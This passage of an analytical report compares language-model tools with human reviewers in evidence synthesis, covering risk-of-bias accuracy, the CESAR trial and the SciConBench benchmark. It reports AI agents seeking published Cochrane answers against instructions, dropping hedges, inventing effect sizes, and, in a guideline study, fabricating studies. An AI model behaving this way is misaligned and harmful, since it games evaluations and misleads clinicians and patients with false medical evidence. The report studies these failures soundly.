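The two results also support different conclusions, by the definition that Hamilton and colleagues used for human replications. AutoSynthesis found a significant advantage for language models (p < 0.001). The experts' SMD of 0.020 was almost certainly not significant, because with 17,422 people in two equal groups, the standard error is at least 2/√17,422, or 0.015.

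The sets of studies explain part of the difference:

| | Experts | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 7 | 8 |
| Found by both | 5 | 5 |
| Found by only one | 2 | 3 |

AutoSynthesis didn't find one of the two missing studies and couldn't download the other. Of its three additional studies, one was newer than the experts' search and one was a preprint on a site they had not searched. The third didn't belong because it measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them. The developers report a recall of 71.4% (5 of 7) and a "corrected" recall of 85.7%. The correction may be fair to the software, but it doesn't add the missing study to the pooled result.

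AutoSynthesis also had a much easier screening task than otto-SR because its search returned only 28 records. The developers capped the number of records from each database to save money. A cap like this could exclude an important trial before screening begins.

Agreement was weaker for individual studies than in the pooled comparison. Seven effects appeared in both analyses, with a correlation of 0.69 that could be due to chance given so few points (p = 0.085). The slope of the line relating them was 1.62, whereas perfect agreement would give a slope of 1.

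Comparing only pooled effects can miss errors in the results recorded for individual trials. Suppose a drug has an SMD of 0.5 in a trial of people with severe depression and 0.1 in an equally large trial of people with mild depression. The pooled SMD is 0.3. If a system swaps the two results, the pooled SMD is still 0.3, but a doctor who looked at the individual trials would think the drug worked better in mild cases.

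### How well models judge risk of bias

Reviewers of randomised trials now usually assess risk of bias with RoB 2, the current version of Cochrane's tool. It covers five domains: the randomisation process, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. The reviewer answers set questions in each domain, and an official algorithm converts the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

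Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 40 trials twice each. Three experienced reviewers assessed the same trials and settled their differences by discussion. The study makes it possible to compare how often the model and a second group of people agreed with Cochrane:

| Part of the assessment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human reviewers |
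|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 75% | 80% |
| Departures from treatment (effect of being assigned to it) | 57.5% | 85% |
| Departures from treatment (effect of adhering to it) | 50% | 95% |
| Missing data | 70% | 85% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Selective reporting | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Overall (effect of being assigned) | 57.5% | 85% |
| Overall (effect of adhering) | 70% | 100% |

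In three domains, the model agreed with Cochrane about as often as the three human reviewers did. On the measurement of outcomes, the reviewers disagreed with Cochrane mainly about symptoms that patients report themselves. When patients knew which treatment they were getting but the staff recording their answers did not, some Cochrane teams treated the outcome as protected from bias, while the three reviewers did not. Agreement of 67.5% with Cochrane is therefore not evidence that a model is worse than a person in this domain.

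The model was much worse than people at judging departures from treatment, partly because it didn't follow the official algorithm. When the researchers applied the algorithm themselves to the model's answers to the individual questions, its agreement with Cochrane on adherence rose from 50% to 77.5%, and its overall agreement in those trials rose from 70% to 90%. MetaRigor's developers found the same thing when they had a program apply the rules. Even 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because both human groups rated all 20 of those trials "high risk", so always giving that answer would have scored 100%.

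In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) tested o3-mini-high, one of otto-SR's models, on 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews. They merged "some concerns" with "high risk", so the model only had to separate low-risk domains from the rest. It was right in 73.1% of cases on the first run and 75.9% on the second.

Cochrane's reviewers rated 114 of the 145 domains low risk. A program that answered "low risk" every time would have been right 78.6% of the time, more often than the model, but would have found no problems. The model found 19 of the 31 problems on its first run and 17 on its second. It also flagged 27 domains on the first run and 21 on the second that Cochrane had rated low risk, so more than half of its warnings were wrong by Cochrane's standard. A reviewer could not safely skip the domains the model rated low risk,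 and would have to recheck most of those it flagged.

In 55 of the 74 disagreements, the model found the same facts in the trial report as Cochrane's reviewers but interpreted them differently. In the other 19, the model and the reviewers picked out different information. A link to the right passage would therefore not have prevented most of these errors, just as MetaRigor's links did not prevent wrong choices of result.

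One of the Cochrane assessments used as the answer key contained a typing error that affected three domains. On the second run, the model's answer in one of those domains happened to match the error, so correcting the key lowered the model's accuracy in that domain from 82.8% to 79.3%.

otto-SR's agreement of 0.98 on RoB 2 looks far better than either of these results, but it comes from a different measure, Gwet's AC2. This adjusts for chance agreement and can give partial credit for near misses, such as "some concerns" in place of "high risk". It also stays high when most of the ratings are the same. If 90 of 100 domains were at low risk, a program that always answered "low risk" would get 0.89 on the simplest version of Gwet's measure and 0 on the more familiar Cohen's kappa. Getting 0.98 that way would require about 98% of the ratings to be identical, so the score still suggests that otto-SR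 did well. Its agreement was lower, 0.74, on QUADAS-2, the equivalent tool for studies of diagnostic tests. No human group took part in that phase, so there is nothing to set against either number.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini-high are old models. Newer ones may judge better, but risk-of-bias assessment was also among MetaRigor's weakest stages in November 2026. Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for the human reviewers. That speed makes a model attractive as a second reader, with a person looking again wherever its judgement differs from theirs.

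### How rarely evaluations describe their safeguards

Developers usually improve a system by changing its prompts and checking whether the score goes up. If they use the same studies for the published test, the published score will be too high. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on a test set with 50 eligible studies, and each prompt would find 90% of eligible studies in the long run. If the prompts' results were independent, the best of the 20 would be expected to find about 97% by luck alone. Real prompts tend to miss the same studies, which reduces the inflation but does not eliminate it.

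The usual protection is to lock the test set, which means setting it aside until all the prompts are final. Both teams that tested RoB 2 took a similar precaution by developing their prompts on a few trials that they left out of the final test. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues searched for every evaluation of language models on review tasks up to December 2025 and found 229 studies covering 440 tasks. In 99.8% of the tasks, all but one, the evaluators did not report locking the test set before they refined their prompts.

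Some of the others may have locked the test set without mentioning it, so the fault may lie only in their reporting. Other details were missing too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for reporting was 0.52, but it was 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. Without a protocol, a reader can't tell whether the researchers chose their measure of success before or after seeing the results.

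Evaluators claimed that the model beat a comparator in 64.8% of tasks and was ready for practical use in 47.5%, although they nearly always qualified the second claim. Christian Cao, otto-SR's lead developer, co-authored this critique, and its concerns apply to his own field.

*PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a separate study of how researchers report AI-assisted reviewing, found a similar tension within individual papers. Of 118 papers whose overall verdict on a language model was purely positive, 52% also reported that the model fell short of a reliability requirement. Papers that presented a software product reported fewer details of their evaluation than other papers, regardless of which stage of the review the product was for.

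### What RAISE asks of developers and reviewers

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, have endorsed the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. Their joint position statement, Flemyng (2025), allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. A person has to oversee its use, and the published review has to disclose any AI that made or suggested a judgement.

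The demands on developers are more detailed. In explaining how it chooses tools, Cochrane quotes several of them:

- evaluate the tool with suitable methods and follow a protocol;
- publish the full results, including those that show no benefit;
- explain how the system works, without needless appeals to commercial confidentiality;
- declare funding and other interests;
- keep people in control of the system;
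- do not market a tool for reviews without robust evidence that it works.

A platform that uses AI for several tasks needs a separate assessment of each one. For example, otto-SR's 96.7% sensitivity in screening is not evidence that its risk-of-bias judgements are accurate, and its developers tested the two tasks separately.

RAISE also states that "writing prompts for a language model is building an AI tool", though few clinicians who ask a chatbot to summarise the trials on a treatment would see it that way. Under this definition, a reviewer who writes their own prompt for a chatbot to extract data takes on some of a developer's duties, including checking how well the prompt works.

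The guidance alone can't show whether developers followed it. They can thoroughly describe an evaluation that they ran on convenient data, so the more demanding test is for other people to use the tools on reviews whose answers nobody knows yet.

### Testing tools inside reviews that are still under way

Cochrane is running such a test, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR). There is demand for it. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents working on reviews, guidelines and similar assessments had used an automation tool. Many had since stopped using a tool they had tried, and the biggest obstacle was not knowing enough about how well the tools performed.

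*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, a protocol by Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), takes its design from the adaptive platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments. Investigators in a platform trial compare several treatments with a shared control group, drop those that do badly at interim analyses and add new ones without starting again, whereas an ordinary trial compares one treatment with one control group and then stops. The platform design suits AI tools, which may be out of date by the time a conventional evaluation is published.

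Here the "treatments" are AI tools, and the control is the conventional method, in which two trained researchers do each step independently. The study works as follows:

1. Author teams update 10 to 15 existing Cochrane reviews. The investigators chose these for convenience, not at random.
2. Block randomisation decides which tool goes to which review. This means assigning the tools by chance in small batches, so that each one gets a similar number of reviews.
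3. For each update, the investigators compare conventional, semi-automated and fully automated versions of three tasks: abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.
4. At interim analyses, they drop any tool that misses the performance thresholds and can replace it with one from a reserve list.

Because the reviews are still in progress, a tool's training data can't include the updated results. It may include the earlier versions of the reviews, so the tool could still recognise the older trials.

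The investigators will measure accuracy, working time and ease of use. They will also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results are stable. They will grade each error as major, moderate or inconsequential, where a major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion, and then measure how the errors affect the meta-analyses and the certainty ratings. These effects are the most valuable outcome for judging whether conclusions remain faithful to the trials. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, calls it the first study that aims to quantify these effects.

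### Which tools Cochrane chose

Developers submitted 48 proposals, and 18 met the initial criteria for workflow coverage, maturity and cost. Cochrane scored these on their alignment with RAISE, the quality of their existing evaluations, their usability and the developers' commitment to support. Nine went to a panel of seven advisers, who removed two for lack of public evaluations and ranked the rest. The top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, entered the study, and the other five form the reserve list. The selection relied on information from the developers, since nobody at Cochrane had yet used the tools in a review for this purpose.

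otto-SR was among the nine. In his slides for the National Academies, Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, lists its alignment with RAISE as 7 out of 10, compared with 8 for Nested Knowledge and 6 for Laser AI. Cochrane excluded agents that carry out several tasks in a row without human oversight, so CESAR will not show how a review fares when a system runs from search to conclusion unattended.

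The slides also list a conflict of interest. RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, has a partnership with Nested Knowledge and bought a stake in the company in 2024. He reports no personal financial relationship with the makers of either tool. The randomisation and preset thresholds limit how far a preference could influence the results, though grading an error as "major" or "moderate" still requires judgement.

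### The thresholds for dropping a tool

There is no agreed standard for "good enough" performance, so the CESAR team based most of its thresholds on a survey of what people who use or produce reviews expect. Each measure has two limits, and missing either one is enough to drop a tool:

| Measure | Drop if the estimate is below | Drop if the upper end of its 95% CI is below |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of screening | 80% | 95% |
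| Specificity of full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity of data extraction | 90% | 98% |

The second limit is meant to keep only tools that could plausibly be as good as demanding users want. A tool that found 45 of 50 eligible studies would be kept, because the interval around its 90% sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%. One that found 43 would be dropped, because its interval ends at about 93%. The investigators will also drop a tool if major errors affect more than 3% of what it extracts.

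These limits are much stricter than ordinary human performance. The human screeners in the otto-SR study had a sensitivity of 81.7%, which would only just have met the first limit and would have missed the second unless the test was very small. otto-SR would have passed on screening but probably failed on data extraction, even though it was more accurate than the people it was compared with. Its extraction accuracy was 93.1% on 4,495 data points, with a confidence interval that ends below 94%. The comparison is inexact because accuracy and sensitivity are different measures, but it shows that a tool could fail CESAR's limits while making fewer mistakes than the reviewers it would replace.

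One reason to hold software to a higher standard than people is that a widely used tool that always misreads the same kind of table would affect hundreds of reviews, while one person's bad habits affect only a few. Still, the comparison with the human teams matters as well as whether a tool stayed in the study.

The journal version of the protocol appeared in August 2026. Knowledgespeak, a publishing trade news service, reported that the team aimed to finish in the second half of 2026 and then write up the results. No results seem to be public yet. The planned analysis is exploratory and descriptive. At most 15 reviews will be split between two tools, so each tool will get no more than seven or eight. That is enough to measure accuracy on thousands of records, but too few to detect an occasional changed conclusion. Even if AI errors changed none of the 15 conclusions, the true rate of changed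 conclusions could be as high as about 20%.

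## SciConBench: agents that search the web for evidence

SciConBench is the largest test so far of agents that go from search to conclusion without supervision, which CESAR excludes. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a clinical question and access to the web, then compared the paragraph it wrote with the conclusion of a Cochrane review on the same question. The agent has to find the evidence and write the conclusion itself, whereas MedEvidence supplied the trials and offered five possible answers. The team released the benchmark in June 2026 and has since added newer models.

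### From a Cochrane review to a list of facts

Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 turn the objectives in each review's abstract into a question, and used the review authors' conclusions as the reference answer. They started with 9,107 reviews in January 2026, and monthly updates brought the total to 9,214 questions by October.

One review assessed the effects of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer. The reviewers found 21 trials and concluded, mostly with low or very low certainty, that the therapy may slightly improve how people rate their own insomnia. An agent given this question has to reach a similar conclusion from what it finds online.

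Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92 faithful to the objectives. One that failed came from a review of stem cell injections for arthritis of the knee. Its reviewers had also planned to keep the review up to date, so GPT-5 added a question about how a regularly updated review could help.

Even a faithful question can be hard to answer in the expected way, because many objectives don't name the outcomes. The insomnia reviewers looked mainly at insomnia severity, sleep quality and serious adverse events. An agent given only the question might reasonably write about fatigue or mood, but that wouldn't match the reference answer.

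To compare two paragraphs, the researchers split both into atomic facts, each holding a single piece of information:

1. GPT-5.1 divides each sentence into separate facts.
2. It replaces vague references, such as "this treatment", with what they refer to.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, adds any missing condition or comparison.
4. GPT-5 mini removes facts that don't help to answer the question. This step applies only to the agents' answers.
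5. It removes duplicates.

For example, "Chlorhexidine cord care reduces newborn deaths in the community and probably reduces infections after hospital births" would become two facts. The second would include the word "probably", so this method can detect when a hedge is dropped, which MedEvidence could not.

Two doctors checked 469 facts and found 96.4% of them faithful to the original sentence. In one of the failures, the agent had correctly written that "some studies" noted less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin, but the model turned this into a broader association. An error like this counts against the agent.

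### How the score works

Precision measures how well the agent's facts agree with the Cochrane review, and recall measures how much of the reviewers' conclusion the agent covered. F1 combines the two:

Precision = (supported facts / all facts in the answer) × (1 − contradicted facts / all facts in the answer)

Recall = reference facts covered by the answer / all reference facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

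Suppose an agent's answer contains 20 facts. The review supports ten, contradicts two and doesn't address the other eight. Precision is 10/20 × (1 − 2/20), or 0.45. If the answer covers four of the ten facts in the authors' conclusions, recall is 0.40 and F1 is about 0.42. The published F1 scores are averages over all the reviews, so they differ slightly from F1 scores calculated from the average precision and recall.

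Contradictions have little effect on this score. If the review had not addressed the two facts it contradicted, precision would have been 0.50 and F1 about 0.44, only 0.02 higher. The formula also weights every fact equally, so a fact about the need for more research counts as much as one about whether a treatment saves lives. An agent could therefore get the main finding backwards and still outscore one that got it right but left out several minor outcomes.

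### Who decides whether a fact is supported

Jung and colleagues had two doctors label a sample of facts and a third settle disagreements. For precision, the doctors compared 129 facts with the full Cochrane reviews and labelled each one supported, contradicted or not supported. For recall, they checked whether the agents' answers covered 119 facts from the reviewers' conclusions.

The first two doctors gave the same label to 69% of the facts for precision, which measures whether a review supports a statement (Cohen's kappa 0.52). For recall, they gave the same label to 83% (kappa 0.66).

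Doctors took about six minutes to check each fact. The first round of testing produced nearly 139,000 facts to check for precision alone, which would take one doctor almost seven years of full-time work. The researchers therefore used an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which takes about two seconds per fact. Its labels matched the doctors' final labels for 83% of facts when checking precision and 90% when checking recall, and it agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

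These figures are probably a little too high. The researchers tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings for each task, and reported the best result on the same facts they had used to choose it. For precision, the best combination used a temperature of 0.2. With the same prompt, the judge was right 79% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 78% at a temperature of 1. There is no obvious reason for 0.2 to beat both, so luck probably played a part. Lai and colleagues found that nearly every evaluation of AI reviewing tools also lacked a locked test set.

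The judge also has less information than the doctors had. It reads only the abstract and the plain-language summary, because many full reviews are behind a paywall. If a fact appears only in the body of the review, the judge should label it "not supported".

The judge can also be too literal. One agent wrote that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with colds or acute rhinosinusitis. Both doctors accepted this because the review had found no benefit for colds or for a closely related condition, acute purulent rhinitis. The judge rejected it because the wording was different. Both problems make agents look less accurate than they are.

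An unsupported fact may still be true. If an agent correctly reported that therapy for insomnia reduced fatigue in some cancer trials, the judge would probably find nothing about it in the abstract. The researchers' instructions encouraged such extra facts by asking agents to discuss the strengths and limitations of the evidence and what further research would help. Reference conclusions averaged 10.5 facts, while the agents' answers averaged between 16 and 54.

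### Why the agents need a clean room

A web search for one of these questions will often find the Cochrane review that answers it. An agent can then copy the conclusion without reading the trials. That may be best for a doctor who wants an answer, but it doesn't show whether the agent can work out the answer from the trials, as it would have to when no recent review exists.

Jung and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways. They tested the agents on the 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the original models. They also ran the agents in a clean room, where a filter checks everything the search tools return and removes Cochrane's own pages, other material that mentions Cochrane or the review's title, and search results dated after the review. Some leakage remains, and the researchers revise the filter as they discover it.

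In the clean room, the filter removed material from 50% to 82% of Google searches, excluding one agent that rarely used Google. These percentages overstate how often agents came across the answer, because the filter also removes unrelated Cochrane pages and newer studies. Still, the researchers saw agents look for the published conclusion despite instructions not to use Cochrane reviews.

The filter can also hide legitimate evidence, because trial reports and reviews by other teams often cite Cochrane, and an agent can't open a page that does. In a manual check, about 7% of the blocked results were harmless. The filter blocked at most 7% of the web pages that agents tried to open, so losing legitimate evidence probably had only a small effect on the scores.

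An agent may also have evidence that the reviewers lacked. The insomnia reviewers searched for trials in April 2025 and published their review at the end of October. If an agent found a trial published between those dates, the filter would let it through, and the judge might mark the trial's results as unsupported.

### Scores with and without the clean room

Jung and colleagues first tested eight systems and later added four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows F1 scores for nine of the twelve. "No search" means the model answered from memory.

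| System | No search | Open search | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
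| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

All twelve systems scored lower in the clean room, and the best, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, lost a third of its score. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the systems' performance with open search came from finding the published answer. This is the most likely explanation, since nothing else the filter removes seems important enough to cause such a large drop. The open-search scores are also hard to interpret, because an agent that followed the instruction to avoid Cochrane reviews would score lower than one that ignored it.

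The clean-room scores are also almost the same as the scores without search. Of the seven models tested both ways, four scored higher with the clean-room tools, by at most 0.022, and three scored lower. The test can't reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.037. GPT-5.1 made an average of 13 searches and page visits per question, and its score fell from 0.332 without search to 0.300 with the clean-room tools.

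There are several possible reasons. A model may remember earlier editions of the same reviews, which no search filter can remove. Even an agent that has read nothing may match many Cochrane conclusions with general statements, such as that the evidence is limited and larger trials are needed. Agents read GPT-5 mini's summaries of web pages instead of the pages themselves, and these summaries may leave out important numbers. The agents may also not have found the right trials. In MedEvidence, supplying the trials nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy.

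Giving the agents the same trials as the reviewers and scoring their conclusions again would help to separate these explanations. A large improvement would suggest that the main problem was finding the trials or reading them in full. If the scores barely changed, either the agents are poor at combining evidence or the score doesn't detect when they combine it well.

Nearly all the systems did worse on treatment reviews, which made up 238 of the 268, than on other kinds, such as prognosis reviews. Jung and colleagues suggest this is because treatment reviews require agents to combine effect estimates from several randomised trials. Low scores were spread fairly evenly across medical fields.

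### How often the agents contradicted Cochrane

Depending on the system and the search setting, between 45% and 84% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that the judge considered contradicted. This sounds alarming, but it depends heavily on the length of the answer:

| System and setting | Facts per answer | Facts contradicted | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, open search | 54 | 4.3% | 84.0% |
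| o3-deep-research, clean room | 30 | 6.3% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open search | 19 | 6.7% | 62.7% |
| DR Tulu, clean room | 16 | 5.3% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.1 has the best figure in the second-to-last column and the worst in the last. Its individual facts were less likely to be contradicted than Gemini 3 Pro's, but it wrote almost three times as many.

The judge is also more likely to find a false contradiction in a longer answer. If it wrongly labelled 2% of facts as contradicted, an answer with 50 facts and no real contradictions would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 33% for an answer with 20 facts. Some contradictions are mild, because the doctors' guidelines count a fact as contradicted if it overstates or overgeneralises what the review found, as well as if it states the opposite.

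In the clean room, the judge rated 45.0% of o3-deep-research's facts as supported, 6.3% as contradicted and 48.7% as not addressed. About 88% of the facts that the judge could check therefore agreed with the review. The agent's F1 was low, at 0.337, mainly because it wrote a lot that the abstract didn't address and left out much of what the reviewers concluded, rather than because what it wrote was wrong.

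But 6.3% of 30 facts is about two contradictions per answer. Whether these would mislead a doctor depends on which facts are contradicted, and the benchmark doesn't measure that.

### How the conclusions went wrong

The researchers read 30 of the generated conclusions to see why they disagreed with Cochrane. In some, the agent got the direction of the effect wrong. For a question about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research, with open search, wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found "no statistically significant improvement in survival or functional recovery" with early open surgery. Cochrane's reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths.

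In this example, the agent may have correctly reported the two trials it cited, STICH and STICH II, which are well known and did not find a significant benefit. It was describing early open surgery, while Cochrane's conclusion covers surgery to remove the clot in general. A reader would still get the wrong idea of what the evidence as a whole suggests.

Gemini 3 Pro failed more clearly on the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure. It called the diet a "powerful intervention" for preventing cardiovascular disease and cited "high-quality evidence". Cochrane's reviewers found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. Gemini's sentence combined the diet's effect on risk factors with its effect on the disease itself, but good evidence that a diet lowers blood pressure doesn't establish that it prevents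 heart attacks.

Other conclusions were too general. When asked about programmes to change the health behaviour of children under ten with obesity, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro reported "modest but clinically meaningful reductions in BMI" and consistent improvements in physical activity, diet and knowledge. Jung and colleagues compared this with a passage from Cochrane's review, which says only that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life. The agent did not mention quality of life, and it presented the benefits without a "may".

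The researchers also examined the complete logs of 20 runs to find the stage at which errors arose. They found failures of synthesis in 18 runs and failures of retrieval or source selection in six, so at least four runs had both. In some of the synthesis failures, the agent turned "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment works, even when it had retrieved the Cochrane review. In others, it gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources it had retrieved.

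The retrieval failures included choosing older studies over newer and better ones, and using studies of the wrong patients or treatments. Jung and colleagues conclude that most failures arise in synthesis. This is plausible and agrees with the DASH example, but the count of six retrieval failures may be too low because a log doesn't show trials that the agent never found. An inspector can detect an invented number by comparing the answer with the sources, but would have to know the literature to notice a missing trial.

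### Newer models

SciConBench tests new models every month. According to its dashboard, each round covers the latest model from each of seven leading developers, along with three older models for comparison. All the models work in the clean room. They answer a fixed core set of questions, which keeps scores comparable over time, and questions from recently published reviews, which are less likely to be in their training data.

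For the September 2026 release, the researchers tested seven recent models on 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came first with an F1 of 0.411. The other six were close together, between 0.299 and 0.324. Four of the seven show how differently models arrive at their scores:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
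| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.284 | 0.463 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.264 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.372 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's score is 0.074 higher than the best clean-room score in the original test, but the two tests used different sets of reviews. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 0.308 on a sample of the earlier set and 0.323 on the later one. The two sets therefore seem about equally difficult, and most of the improvement is probably real.

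GPT-6.1 Sol leads because of its precision. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 covered slightly more of Cochrane's conclusions, but the reviews supported a smaller share of what they wrote. Length may explain part of the difference, because longer answers in the original test generally had higher recall and lower precision. If GPT-6.1 Sol was more precise only because it wrote fewer facts that the abstracts didn't address, its answers would be easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

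No scores for models released after September seem to be public yet.

### What a good score would be

Jung and colleagues compare these results with an upper limit of 0.95, which they got by scoring the conclusions of 100 of the reviews as if an agent had written them. This shows that splitting a text into facts and judging them lowers the score only slightly when the answer is exactly right.

SciConBench doesn't show what a competent human would score. Reviewers working independently would choose some different outcomes, include some different trials and word their conclusions differently. For example, Imdad and colleagues and Cochrane gave the same cord-care evidence different certainty ratings. If the benchmark graded either review against the other, it would count a correctly reported rating as a mistake. Human reviews would probably score well below 0.95 against each other, though nobody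 knows how far below.

The researchers explain that they have no independent human baseline because a Cochrane review can take more than two years to produce. But a baseline might not require new reviews, because other teams have already published systematic reviews on many of these questions at around the same time as Cochrane. Researchers could split those reviews' conclusions into facts and score them as if they came from an agent. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.411 would look respectable if the reviews averaged 0.5, but poor if they averaged 0.85.

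Without such a figure, the clean-room scores are more useful for comparing agents with each other than for judging how far they fall short of human reviewers.

### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues also put the same 268 questions to three tools that people already use for health information. Google AI Overview is the summary that appears above some search results, Google AI Mode is a chat version of the search engine, and OpenEvidence is a tool for clinicians. None ran in the clean room, so they could use the published Cochrane reviews.

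| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Facts contradicted | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence was clearly the best of the three. Its facts were about half as likely to be contradicted as those of the Google tools, and about 95% of the facts that the judge could check against a review agreed with that review. The figures in the last column are closer together because OpenEvidence's answers were longer. But OpenEvidence still left out almost half of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions.

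OpenEvidence's F1 is close to the 0.508 that o3-deep-research got with open search, but the two may not be equally good. The researchers told o3-deep-research not to use Cochrane reviews, but the question they sent to OpenEvidence didn't include that instruction.

The correct answer was available online, so SciConBench argues that the three tools' errors come from poor synthesis. But the tools may also have failed to find the review. The cause makes little difference to a patient or doctor who relies on the answer. It matters more to developers, because a tool that fails to find the latest Cochrane review needs better search, while one that finds it but drops the "may" from its conclusion needs a check on its wording.

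The questions were also more precise than most people's. They came from the objectives of published reviews, and the researchers asked each tool for a paragraph on the best available evidence, including its limitations and contradictions. The audit doesn't show how the tools would answer a patient who types a few words about a symptom, or a clinician using OpenEvidence who needs to know what to do for a particular person with several illnesses.

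## Clinical answer tools and treatment decisions

The number of US clinicians using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, which describes a paper that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* in October. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that about 952,000 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent the platform about 271 million questions over that period.

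A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, and such questions made up anywhere from 35% to 88% of a specialty's total. The share was highest in emergency medicine, partly by definition, since emergency doctors treat every kind of illness. Still, many users ask about subjects where they are less likely to notice a wrong answer.

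The *JAMA* paper describes use but doesn't measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the medical site iamedicale.

### The route from a summary to a patient

AI-generated text influences treatment most directly when a doctor asks a question, reads the answer and prescribes. It can also influence treatment through clinical guidelines, where a single error could affect every patient whose doctor follows them. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had two models draft updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma, then checked the drafts by hand. They counted 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's. Both models tended to describe modest effects as "practice-changing". GPT also took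 the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies.

Researchers have documented that models misstate trials, and in experiments, doctors have given up correct answers after reading wrong advice. Distorted summaries could plausibly injure patients, but these experiments used test cases, so how often that has happened is unknown.

### What OpenEvidence's makers claim

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model was the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). But the questions are multiple choice, and a model can choose the right drug without being able to report accurately how well the drug worked in a trial.

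The company has also added EvidenceGrade, a feature that uses the GRADE framework to rate the quality of medical literature while the user waits (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). If the ratings are right, they could convey the uncertainty that was lost with the word "may". Even human reviewers, however, disagreed about the certainty of the cord-care evidence. GRADE is also meant to rate all the evidence on one outcome together, so a grade for a single article would mean something different.

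The largest comparison of OpenEvidence with other models measured physicians' preferences. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The physicians worked in the relevant specialty and didn't know which system had written each answer. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won.

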